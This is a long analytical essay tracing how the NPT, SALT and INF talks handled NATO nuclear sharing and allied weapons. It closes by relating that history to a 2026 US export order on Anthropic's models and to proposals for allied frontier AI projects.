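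Gromyko had asked for more than this the previous September, when he told Rusk that the two powers must completely share their interpretation of what the treaty allowed. The Americans settled for Soviet silence, which was enough for the allies' purposes, probably because they doubted that any Soviet minister would put his name to a defence of NATO's nuclear planning.

They also worded their answers to make it easier for Moscow to stay silent. Officials cut Bonn's twelve questions to four and sent the revised list to the allies on 4 April. The answers said the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, and then, topic by topic, that it "does not deal with" what NATO was doing. None of them claimed Soviet approval.

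### The four answers

Alberque reprints the final text of the answers. The United States told its allies that the treaty covered bombs, warheads and other nuclear explosives but not aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems. A nuclear state could transfer delivery systems, or control over them, to anyone, provided no warhead went with them. This protected the ally's control of delivery systems under two-key arrangements.

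Under the 1967 answers, the allies could discuss and plan nuclear defence as long as this led to no transfer of weapons or of control over them. The NPG could therefore debate targets and strategy, but its members could not acquire the power to order a launch.

The answer on deployment was more contentious. Under it, the United States could keep weapons on allied territory if it owned and controlled them, because this involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty "would no longer be controlling". In January Foster had spoken of a general war. The new wording was broader, since governments can decide to go to war long before anyone fires a nuclear weapon, and it did not specify whose decision would count.

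The last answer was about a united Europe. None of the four answers covered the training of allied crews, which Foster had discussed with Knappstein and which later became central to Russia's complaint.

Foster handed the questions and answers to Roshchin in Geneva on 28 April 1967. According to Alberque, the Soviets took the document without comment. In March their delegates had still been criticising West Germany in the ENDC, but when the committee met again on 18 May, the Soviet speech repeated the principles of the 1965 General Assembly resolution and did not mention NATO. No later Soviet speech in the treaty talks mentioned alliances or the American answers.

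### The European option

Some of the longest arguments among the allies were about whether the treaty would let a future European state have nuclear weapons. De Gaulle had spoken of a united Europe with French nuclear weapons at its core, and supporters of integration such as Jean Monnet expected a future union to take over the British and French arsenals. West Germany and Italy did not want the treaty to rule out that possibility.

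The United States answered that a new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members. The federation would have to control all of its external security, including defence and related foreign policy, but could leave other matters, such as schools or taxes, to its member governments. This relies on the ordinary rule that a successor state can take over its predecessor's position. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in the treaty in 1991 on much the same principle, though through a break-up rather than a merger.

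Anything looser than a federation would count as a recipient under Article I. The answer stated that the treaty barred transferring nuclear weapons, including ownership of them, to a "multilateral entity". France could not give its warheads to a European defence community, a joint command or a fleet owned by several governments, even if all of them were working towards a federation, because the political union had to come first. A federation without Britain or France would have no nuclear status to inherit. The United States could not give American warheads even to a federation that had inherited nuclear status, because Article I forbids transfers to nuclear states as well. The present European Union does not qualify as a federation by this test, since its members keep their own armed forces and foreign policies.

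Alberque reports that in Geneva in June 1966 the Soviets objected to nuclear status for a future European federation, and that in September Dobrynin asked Foster whether such a state might gain the power to launch American weapons. Foster promised that the United States would never give up its veto over its own weapons. His answer did not cover British or French weapons, the ones a federation could inherit. The Soviet Union still did not challenge the American statement in 1967. It may have judged the federation too remote to be worth a quarrel, particularly as West Germany would have had to give up its independence to benefit.

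### West Germany joins

The allies also argued for months about inspection. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already inspected their civil nuclear plants, and they did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) simply to take over. Because of this dispute, the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 left Article III, on inspection, blank. The two powers filled it in only in January 1968.

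The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, but West Germany did not sign until 28 November 1969, about five weeks after Brandt became chancellor. It made ratification depend on an inspection agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, which the two organisations signed in 1973. Bonn ratified on 2 May 1975, the same day as Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It declared that its security continued to rest on NATO and that nobody could interpret the treaty in a way that hindered European unification, the point in the American answers that had mattered most to it.

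Selezneva credits the success of the talks on Articles I and II partly to Brandt as the new chancellor. But he was foreign minister while the two powers were completing the text, and he became chancellor more than a year after the treaty opened for signature. His change of policy better explains why West Germany signed the treaty than how it was worded. Moscow had wanted West Germany's signature above all others, and it deposited its own ratification on 5 March 1970, a little over three months after West Germany signed.

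### What the silence was worth

Alberque argues that the two powers together drafted the treaty to be compatible with NATO's existing arrangements. Selezneva writes only that the Soviet Union "allegedly" accepted those arrangements, and describes the outcome as "an agreement to disagree", a phrase she takes from the historian David Gill. Both writers' institutional ties may matter here. Alberque headed NATO's arms control section when he wrote, though he was writing in a personal capacity, and Selezneva's chapter comes from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute.

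They also differ over what happened when Moscow received the answers. Selezneva, drawing on Timerbaev, reports that the Soviet government firmly replied that it would not accept any one-sided interpretation as binding. The Americans assured Moscow that it would not be bound, and said that they took full responsibility for what they had told their allies. This is hard to reconcile with Moscow receiving the answers "without comments", unless it replied later or through another channel. Timerbaev took part in the negotiations, so his version deserves some weight.

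The reply matters legally because, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that one party produces when a treaty is concluded counts as part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. A government that refuses to be bound by a document has not clearly accepted it. But according to Timerbaev, Moscow also did not call the American answers wrong or offer a different reading of the articles.

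The timing of ratification supports Alberque. Cleveland told the allies that the Soviet Union would not ratify until it had checked what American officials said at the congressional hearings. The questions and answers went into the hearing record on 9 July 1968. Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would not interfere with any existing nuclear arrangements. The Soviet government ratified twenty months after the hearings without objecting publicly, so it could not plausibly claim later that it had misunderstood what Washington thought it was signing.

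Selezneva herself concludes elsewhere in the chapter that Moscow "de facto accepted" the weakened arrangements, so she and Alberque disagree mainly about whether this acceptance had any legal force. The evidence suggests that Soviet leaders agreed to live with two-key weapons and consultation in return for the end of the MLF and a West German signature. It does not show that they agreed these practices were lawful. On training, the Soviet silence of April 1967 is even weaker evidence, because the document Roshchin received did not mention training. In September 1966, however, Soviet negotiators had given up the ban on sharing information about the use of nuclear weapons, which is better evidence on this point.

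A private understanding between two governments also could not settle the question for the other signatories. NATO has maintained that all of them accepted its arrangements, but dozens of governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eight days before the United States published its answers. They could have known from newspapers and UN debates that American warheads were in Europe, but they had no official text in which Washington said that the treaty would lapse in wartime.

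For over forty years Moscow mostly restrained its objections to nuclear sharing. According to Selezneva, it still thought that sharing violated the spirit of the treaty, but it kept large nuclear forces on its allies' territory, though it did not let those allies take part in nuclear planning. After the Cold War it withdrew its weapons from Eastern Europe and the other former Soviet republics, and then began to demand that the United States bring its weapons home too.

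### Russia's charge

At a preparatory session in 2014, Russia told assembled treaty members for the first time that NATO was breaking Articles I and II. Its representative, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated the charge in April 2015 at the review conference, which treaty members hold about every five years. He said that both articles "are violated" when NATO trains servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and involves those states in nuclear planning. Russia later extended the complaint to the aircraft, airfields and ground crews that took part.

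Russia made the charge after the United States accused it, in 2014, of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and of breaking its promises to Ukraine. The timing had little to do with any change in NATO's arrangements. Selezneva thinks the missile accusation was the immediate cause, and that the wider crisis let Russian diplomats express an irritation they had long held back. Alberque calls the charge a break with a policy that dated from the mid-1960s. Both can be right, since Moscow had long disliked nuclear sharing but had generally avoided openly accusing NATO of violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

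Soviet negotiators had given up the bans on joint planning and training in September 1966. In making its later charge, Russia also read those bans into the shorter text that replaced them.

### Training in peace, transfer in war

NATO's defenders reply that the arrangements were older than the treaty, that the negotiators addressed them and that later arms agreements did not restrict them. The age of the arrangements proves little by itself, because a treaty can end an existing practice. NATO's case is stronger because the Soviet Union knew about the practice and withdrew its proposed language against it.

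*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), a legal study, gives less weight to the dealings between the two superpowers. Hood points out that other states also negotiated the treaty, and that accounts centred on Washington and Moscow leave out how those states understood its wording. Hood finds the treaty too ambiguous to settle whether a nuclear state may station weapons on an ally's territory, train the ally's crews or plan with it. Mika Hayashi had concluded in 2021 that the treaty permits NATO's nuclear sharing, but Hood objects that Hayashi relied on secondary accounts of the negotiations.

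Much depends on what "transfer" means. If it means moving something from one place to another, flying an American bomb to a base in Germany is a transfer. If it means handing over possession or control, the flight is not a transfer as long as the bomb stays under American guard. The second reading fits the drafting history better, at least between the superpowers, because both kept weapons on their allies' soil and neither intended to stop. The meaning of "control" is equally uncertain. An ally with a seat in the NPG has some influence over nuclear policy, but it cannot order or prevent a launch by itself.

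Hood firmly rejects the American position on war. The body of the treaty does not mention war or provide that its obligations end when one begins. Its withdrawal clause lets a member leave if its supreme interests are in danger, but the member must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. The clause suggests that the drafters expected states to withdraw one by one in an emergency, rather than the treaty to lapse by itself.

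Ford gives the practical answer that neither side in 1966 thought it feasible to worry about treaty provisions during an all-out war between alliances with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. That is probably true, and a court would be unlikely to stop a release of warheads in such a war. But the American answer of 1967 was not limited to all-out war, and NATO cannot defend what it does in peacetime without a legal basis for the release.

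A 2024 report by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association makes this connection. *2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, quotes the report as describing NATO's system as a conditional transfer of control in wartime, which allies are helped to prepare for in peacetime. If the wartime transfer is unlawful, the training is preparation for a breach. Article I also forbids nuclear states to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire nuclear weapons or control over them, so critics of NATO's system do not have to show that trainee pilots handle live nuclear bombs.

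MP-IDSA objects that the American president keeps ultimate control. This is a good answer to the charge about control, at least as Johnson defined the term, because no ally can use the weapon unless the president agrees. It does not answer the charge about the weapon itself, because Article I bans the transfer of weapons as well as of control, and once the president released the weapon, an allied pilot would be carrying an American bomb in an allied aircraft. The United States has therefore needed the wartime exception. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, relied on it in 1969 when he explained how the arrangements fitted the treaty.

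Other governments have tried to rule out the exception. Selezneva traces this effort to the 1985 review conference, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". That phrase left unclear whether arming an ally in war counted as proliferation. Before the 2000 conference, the New Agenda Coalition, a group that includes Ireland, proposed a clearer statement that the treaty's articles bind every member "at all times and in all circumstances".

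Hood suggests that opponents of nuclear sharing would do better to rely on Article VI, which commits members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They would then be arguing that sharing was lawful in 1968 but no longer is.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

Selezneva, writing in about 2021, saw no prospect of Russia stationing nuclear weapons abroad, and thought this left the two sides with no ground for compromise. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belarus held a referendum on a new constitution that removed the country's ban on nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin announced on 25 March 2023 that Russia would deploy tactical nuclear weapons there, and Russian personnel began training Belarusians the following month. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and in December Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said the transfers were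 complete.

Putin defended the plan by saying that the United States had deployed weapons with its allies and trained their pilots for decades. Russia would "do the same", he said, "without violating our obligations". That defence is hard to reconcile with what Ulyanov had said in 2015. If Russia can lawfully train Belarusian crews, NATO membership alone cannot make it unlawful for the United States to train Belgian or German ones. Hood notes that neither Russia nor Belarus has offered a lengthy legal defence beyond this comparison.

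Opponents of both deployments found it easier to be consistent. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) condemned both the American and Russian practices. It proposed that if those governments did not stop, treaty members should vote at the next review conference on whether nuclear sharing was allowed.

### The 2026 review conference

That conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *Outcome Pending Negotiations* (Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete, 2026), which NATO's international staff helped to fund, had predicted that Russia and China would use the conference to attack nuclear sharing. It warned that such criticism might backfire, because allies who lost confidence in American protection could build their own weapons close to Russian and Chinese borders. Rusk had made a similar argument to Gromyko in favor of the MLF.

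Russia's national report to the conference listed nuclear sharing in Europe among the threats to strategic stability and to its own security, which its 2020 report had not done. In 2025 China had asked nuclear states to withdraw their weapons from other countries and not to enter new sharing arrangements, and it pointed out that it gave no ally a nuclear guarantee. Several non-aligned states also criticized sharing, though often in careful terms. In 2024 South Africa called such deployments incompatible with the spirit and objectives of the treaty, "if not the letter". The United States replied that its guarantees supported the treaty by reducing allies' incentives to build a bomb.

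The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included a mild paragraph on nuclear sharing in a draft of 13 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the paragraph noted "ongoing discussion" of sharing arrangements and said that dialogue about Articles I and II could strengthen the treaty, but it did not say that any state was in breach. Several NATO states still objected, and some wanted the text to credit American weapons in Europe with preventing proliferation. The language was gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

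Removing it did not save the conference, which became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure mainly to a clash between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The American delegation said it had been ready to accept the fourth revision. Nuclear sharing was thus a serious dispute in 2026, but it did not decide the outcome. The next review conference will be in 2031.

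### French plans for Europe

While treaty members were arguing about American and Russian weapons, European governments were considering a larger role for French nuclear weapons. MP-IDSA attributes this to the threat from Russia and to doubts about the United States, which promised Europe "critical but more limited support" in its 2026 defence strategy. In July 2025 France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 France announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and host parts of the French strategic air force for short periods. France and Germany also set up a nuclear steering group, which they said would add to NATO's arrangements, not replace them.

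Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark are taking part in the French initiative. Poland, whose communist leaders pressed Khrushchev in 1963 to insist on a ban on multilateral nuclear forces, is also taking part. In its national report, Russia objected to the prospect of "a common European nuclear capability".

The French plan is easier to defend under the American answers of 1967 than NATO's two-key system is. The French president alone would decide on nuclear use, and France would send its own air force abroad. France would not need to hand a bomb to an allied crew, so the plan does not depend on the treaty lapsing in wartime. It would depend on that if German or Polish aircraft carried French weapons. If the participating governments bought a share in the warheads, the arrangement would immediately conflict with Article I, unless those governments had first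 merged into a single state.

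## British, French and West German weapons in the SALT and INF talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred the superpowers from giving nuclear weapons away but did not limit what they built for themselves. They negotiated limits on their own weapons separately, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, and later in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). These talks are relevant to AI because an American agreement with China might also limit what each side builds.

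America's allies took no part in either negotiation, but Britain and France had their own nuclear missiles, and West Germany had missiles that could carry American warheads. The Soviet Union first tried to count allied weapons toward the American total. In SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union left those weapons out and promised not to evade the limits through other states. During the INF talks in 1987, West Germany ended the dispute over its missiles by promising to scrap them.

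### Nine submarines

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze American and Soviet long-range missile forces for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers (tubes holding one missile each), and the United States up to 44 with 710.

Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said in a statement that Moscow would accept a combined total of 50 submarines and 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies, according to the text in *Interim Agreement* (1972), published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States already had 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left the allies nine submarines and 144 launchers. That was sixteen launchers per submarine, the number that British and French submarines carried. Britain had four such submarines in service, and France had commissioned its first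 only the year before, so Moscow was allowing for some that France had yet to finish.

Semenov said that if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed, the Soviet Union would have the right to add the same number. He also said that the agreement "only partially compensates" Moscow for its disadvantage in submarines, and that later talks should deal with American submarine bases abroad. Submarines based at Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland operated much closer to Soviet territory than Soviet submarines did to the United States.

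The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had supported the MLF as a State Department official. He replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity" of the Soviet considerations. Both men repeated their statements on 26 May, the day of the signing. This disagreement was clearer than the one over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Washington openly rejected the Soviet claim and Moscow could not later say that the Americans had not objected.

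The United States had good reason to refuse the Soviet formula. If France had decided to build another submarine, the Soviet Union would have been entitled to build one too, even though France had signed nothing and the United States could not stop the French from building.

### An unwritten offset

The two sides also disagreed about which weapons were strategic. In *Beyond the Bilateral*, a PIR Center study, Zubenko (2025) writes that Moscow applied the word to any weapon that could hit the other country's homeland, wherever it was based. That definition included American aircraft in Europe and British and French submarines, while excluding Soviet missiles that could reach Paris but not New York. The Americans wanted to count only the two superpowers' intercontinental forces.

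American officials privately conceded that the Soviets had a point. In a memorandum to President Ford that Zubenko quotes, Henry Kissinger wrote that British and French submarine missiles were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". He also reported that Leonid Brezhnev was mainly worried about the British missiles and seemed willing to overlook the French ones.

Ford and Brezhnev nevertheless agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each. Moscow received no extra allowance for British or French forces. Zubenko thinks Moscow had been using those forces largely as a bargaining lever, above all to keep its new Backfire bomber outside the limits. The Backfire could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Kissinger hardly raised the bomber at Vladivostok because more than 500 American nuclear systems were based in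 Europe, in addition to the British and French forces, according to a Senate hearing that Zubenko cites. Each side apparently tolerated something it disliked in the other's forces without recording this as a trade.

Moscow returned to the issue in August 1975, when Semenov announced that in the next round of talks his government would raise American systems based near Soviet territory and "nuclear weapons in third countries". The Americans refused to put either on the agenda. When Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, he said that later strategic negotiations would have to include Britain and France.

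### A promise against evasion

Meanwhile, Moscow tried to restrict what the United States could give its allies. The joint draft of November 1975, reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, includes two Soviet articles that Washington had not accepted. One was a non-circumvention clause, which would have barred any action that could lead to the weakening or circumvention of the agreement through a third state. Semenov wanted the United States to add a statement that it would reduce its nuclear systems stationed within reach of Soviet territory.

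The draft's second article went much further. It barred both sides from transferring strategic weapons to other states or helping those states develop them, and it specifically ruled out supplying components, technical descriptions or blueprints.

Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover missiles, the United States could lawfully sell Britain the Polaris missiles for its submarines while Britain made the warheads. The Soviet article would have barred the United States from selling Britain a replacement for Polaris. The American plan in the Ford Library paper was to delete both articles and postpone the subject.

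In Article XII of SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty through any other state or in any other manner. The article left out the proposed ban on transfers and the Soviet wording about actions that might weaken the agreement. But the treaty did not define circumvention, and the allies immediately saw the danger in that.

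The Europeans were most concerned about cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that several of their governments hoped to buy or build. A protocol to the SALT II treaty prohibited both superpowers from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. The Europeans feared that Moscow would get the ban extended and would treat any American help with such missiles as circumvention of the treaty.

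The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) describes how the United States tried to reassure its European allies. In December 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told NATO ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold technology from its allies. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that once the SALT II protocol expired, the United States would be free to supply cruise missiles or the technology for them. Kurt Birrenbach, a West German commentator, called this "a highly doubtful prospect", because temporary limits tend to last while negotiations continue.

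The same Heritage Foundation paper reports that Moscow read the clause as forbidding transfers of cruise missiles or their technology in any form, but the foundation was hostile to the treaty and had this information second-hand. Paul Nitze, who had defended the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the Senate in 1968, was now a leading critic of SALT II. He thought the clause appeared to ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited, and that its effect on components and technology was unclear.

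After the signing, the United States told NATO that the clause would not disturb existing cooperation and that Washington would keep considering allied requests for weapons and technology case by case. As in 1967, the United States was telling its allies what an ambiguous text permitted. This time, however, Moscow had asked for an explicit ban and failed to get it, which favours the American reading.

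In 1980 Britain decided to replace Polaris with the American Trident missile, and in March 1982 President Reagan confirmed to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the United States would supply the more advanced Trident II. The United States never ratified SALT II, because Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But according to FAS, the United States and the Soviet Union had each said that they would comply with it as long as the other did. The treaty's promise against circumvention did not prevent the Trident sale, the largest transfer of strategic missiles to an ally in this period, but the promise was never tested as a binding obligation. British officials continued to worry that a later treaty might stop the sale.

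Soviet pressure may have had some effect even without a ban. Zubenko writes that the United States reportedly became more cautious about giving technical help to Britain and France during the SALT talks. The two allies responded by seriously considering building a missile together in 1973, but they did not go ahead because of the cost, existing commitments and politics.

### Counting missiles against the SS-20

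SALT II did not limit the missiles that worried Western Europe most. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile weapon with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles from the end of 1983, and offered talks on limiting such weapons. All the Pershing IIs were to go to West Germany, as Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

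In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its SS-20s and their predecessors. The Soviets replied that the United States should deploy nothing and that they should keep enough SS-20s to balance the British and French forces. According to Zubenko, they first proposed cutting the SS-20s from 243 to 178, then in 1982 offered a ceiling of 162, the number of missiles they attributed to Britain (64) and France (98).

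The Soviet Union would have matched Britain and France in missiles but had more warheads. Its 162 SS-20s would have carried 486. Britain's Polaris missiles carried up to three warheads each, which could not be aimed separately, and French missiles carried one, so the two allies had about 290 at most. The United States would have had no intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Washington insisted on equal limits for the two superpowers and on leaving British and French forces out.

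Britain and France were just as firm. Their forces were far smaller than the superpowers', and both governments were modernising them. They also feared that a shared ceiling would tie their war plans to American ones. President François Mitterrand complained on French television in 1983 that two foreign countries would be bargaining over French submarines in talks that excluded their own. This was a fair point about the INF talks, but France and Britain also refused to join the parallel talks on strategic weapons (START), which did cover superpower submarines.

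The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. After the talks resumed in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev softened the Soviet position in stages. In October 1985 he proposed separate negotiations with London and Paris, although his negotiators soon linked Soviet cuts to the British and French arsenals again. In January 1986 he asked only that the two countries not enlarge their forces. After his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviets stopped asking to keep missiles as compensation for the British and French forces.

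Gorbachev's own explanation was that the weapons did not matter much. Zubenko quotes a Politburo record of February 1987 in which Gorbachev told his defence minister, "There will be no war with Britain or France." She points out that in both SALT II and INF, the Soviets largely dropped the subject once they had settled the main terms with Washington, which supports the view that they were using it as leverage. But Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in the START talks, told her that Soviet planners always took British and French forces into account when calculating what ceilings they could accept. If so, allied weapons affected the limits even though no treaty mentioned them.

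### Bonn and the Pershing IA

By the summer of 1987 the two powers were close to abolishing all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The last serious obstacle was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which were two-key weapons. Gassert's *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* describes them as ageing weapons from the 1960s that were losing their military usefulness but still had political and symbolic value.

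In June Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted the elimination of the superpowers' shorter-range missiles on the understanding that West Germany would keep its own, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Kohl announces Euromissile position* (1987). In July Moscow agreed to abolish both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, which the newspaper's *Pressure rises on W. Germany to negotiate on its own missiles* described as a new source of pressure on Bonn. A West German defence ministry spokesman still said that the country would keep its missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces. Jürgen Todenhöfer, the disarmament spokesman of Kohl's party, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) that Moscow had brought up the West German missiles only when a deal looked likely.

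The two-key arrangement gave each superpower a reasonable argument. Washington said the missiles were West German and so did not belong in a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Moscow replied, according to Time, that it was less concerned with the missiles than with the warheads, which were American. Britain supported the American position because it feared that including the West German missiles would set a precedent for including its own forces.

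On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would not modernise the missiles and would eventually dismantle them. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offers to Sweep Away Key Obstacle to Arms Pact* reports that he would do so only if the superpowers signed and ratified a treaty eliminating their own missiles worldwide, with reliable verification, and then carried it out. The White House immediately endorsed the decision. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), it said that the missiles "have not been and will not be" a subject for American–Soviet negotiation and that their future was for West Germany to decide, in consultation with NATO.

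Kohl's promise let both superpowers keep their positions, because Moscow could expect the missiles to be removed and Washington had not bargained away an ally's weapons. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov said that the situation had "changed for the better", but his government still wanted an American commitment on the warheads. In September the two foreign ministers reached an agreement in principle. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn to Dismantle Missiles Early* reported that Moscow had not pressed the issue of the Pershing IAs, partly because of Kohl's offer. Bonn then said that it would remove its missiles before the superpowers had finished removing theirs.

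Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty that December. It placed no obligation on West Germany, so Moscow was relying on Kohl's word. Moscow had also sought restrictions on American missile transfers to allies, but the treaty contains no general ban on such transfers. In Article XIV the parties promise only not to take on international obligations that conflict with the treaty. Both sides had accepted almost the same wording in the 1975 SALT draft.

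Kohl's decision caused a serious rift in his coalition, but West Germany gave up relatively little military strength. The missiles were old, and they were nuclear weapons only when fitted with American warheads. Washington could also have ended the arrangement itself, which made Kohl's promise easier to believe. Britain and France owned their warheads and were spending heavily on new submarines and missiles, so a similar promise would have meant giving up far more. In 1986 Gorbachev had asked them only to stop expanding their arsenals, and they did not agree.

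## Proposals for allied frontier AI projects

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the order on 30 June. During the missile talks Britain and France owned weapons that the United States could not take away, but in 2026 no ally had an AI model this strong. The order therefore strengthened the case for proposals that allies build one together.

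### Eighteen days in June

Mythos 5 was especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was the version for the general public. *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey of Uppsala University, reports that on 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 for the first time. The organisations lost access ten days later.

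The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered any release of the two models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

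Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter named China and Russia as concerns. However, it placed the same restrictions on a French hospital as on a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

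The government also took a new view of what an export is. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The government treated access to a model as a transfer of it, although American negotiators had kept the word "access" out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sixty years earlier, in 1966.

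On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, but the ones Anthropic described were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). These terms did not protect the allies against another order.

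Within two days, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. According to Semafor, the restrictions united European leaders in calling for their own frontier models.

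### Access, supply chains and ownership

Most of the discussion at the G7 summit in Evian that week was about access rather than ownership. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Macron argued that this was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any time. At a closed lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set standards, with shared access to frontier models and chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

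Under an access deal, the American company keeps the weights and the American government can still stop the service. The ally can use the model but has no share in it and may have no say in how the company trains it. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany roughly the reverse, a say in planning but no weapon it could use without American consent.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping, in December 2025 to secure what AI computing depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to make its members less vulnerable to pressure from suppliers such as China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early signatories, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first months of 2026. Members promise to coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology, but they do not train a model together,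 and membership does not give a country a copy of an American model.

An allied AI project would go further, because its members would pay for a frontier model and own at least part of it. Proposals differ on whether the United States should be a member.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an allied project led by the United States. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes a project that allied democracies would build without the United States and partly against its wishes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues 2025), a memo published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, leaves out the United States and China. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey restate that case for Sweden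 and for scholars of nuclear disarmament. Hatz also helped to write the Oxford memo, so the two works are not independent.

| | Belfield | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues | Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Britain, EU, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and leading companies | EU, Canada, Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | Bridge powers, not listed | A small founding group from Europe and elsewhere |
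| Funding | Pooled public and private money | About $500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries | Money and contributions in kind | Shared costs; members contribute different resources |
| Compute | Highly secured joint facilities | Spread across member countries | A few core sites, linked to others | Linked data centres in several countries |
| Weights | Joint project, with technology transfer perhaps tiered | A jointly owned company | Founders decide | No rule |
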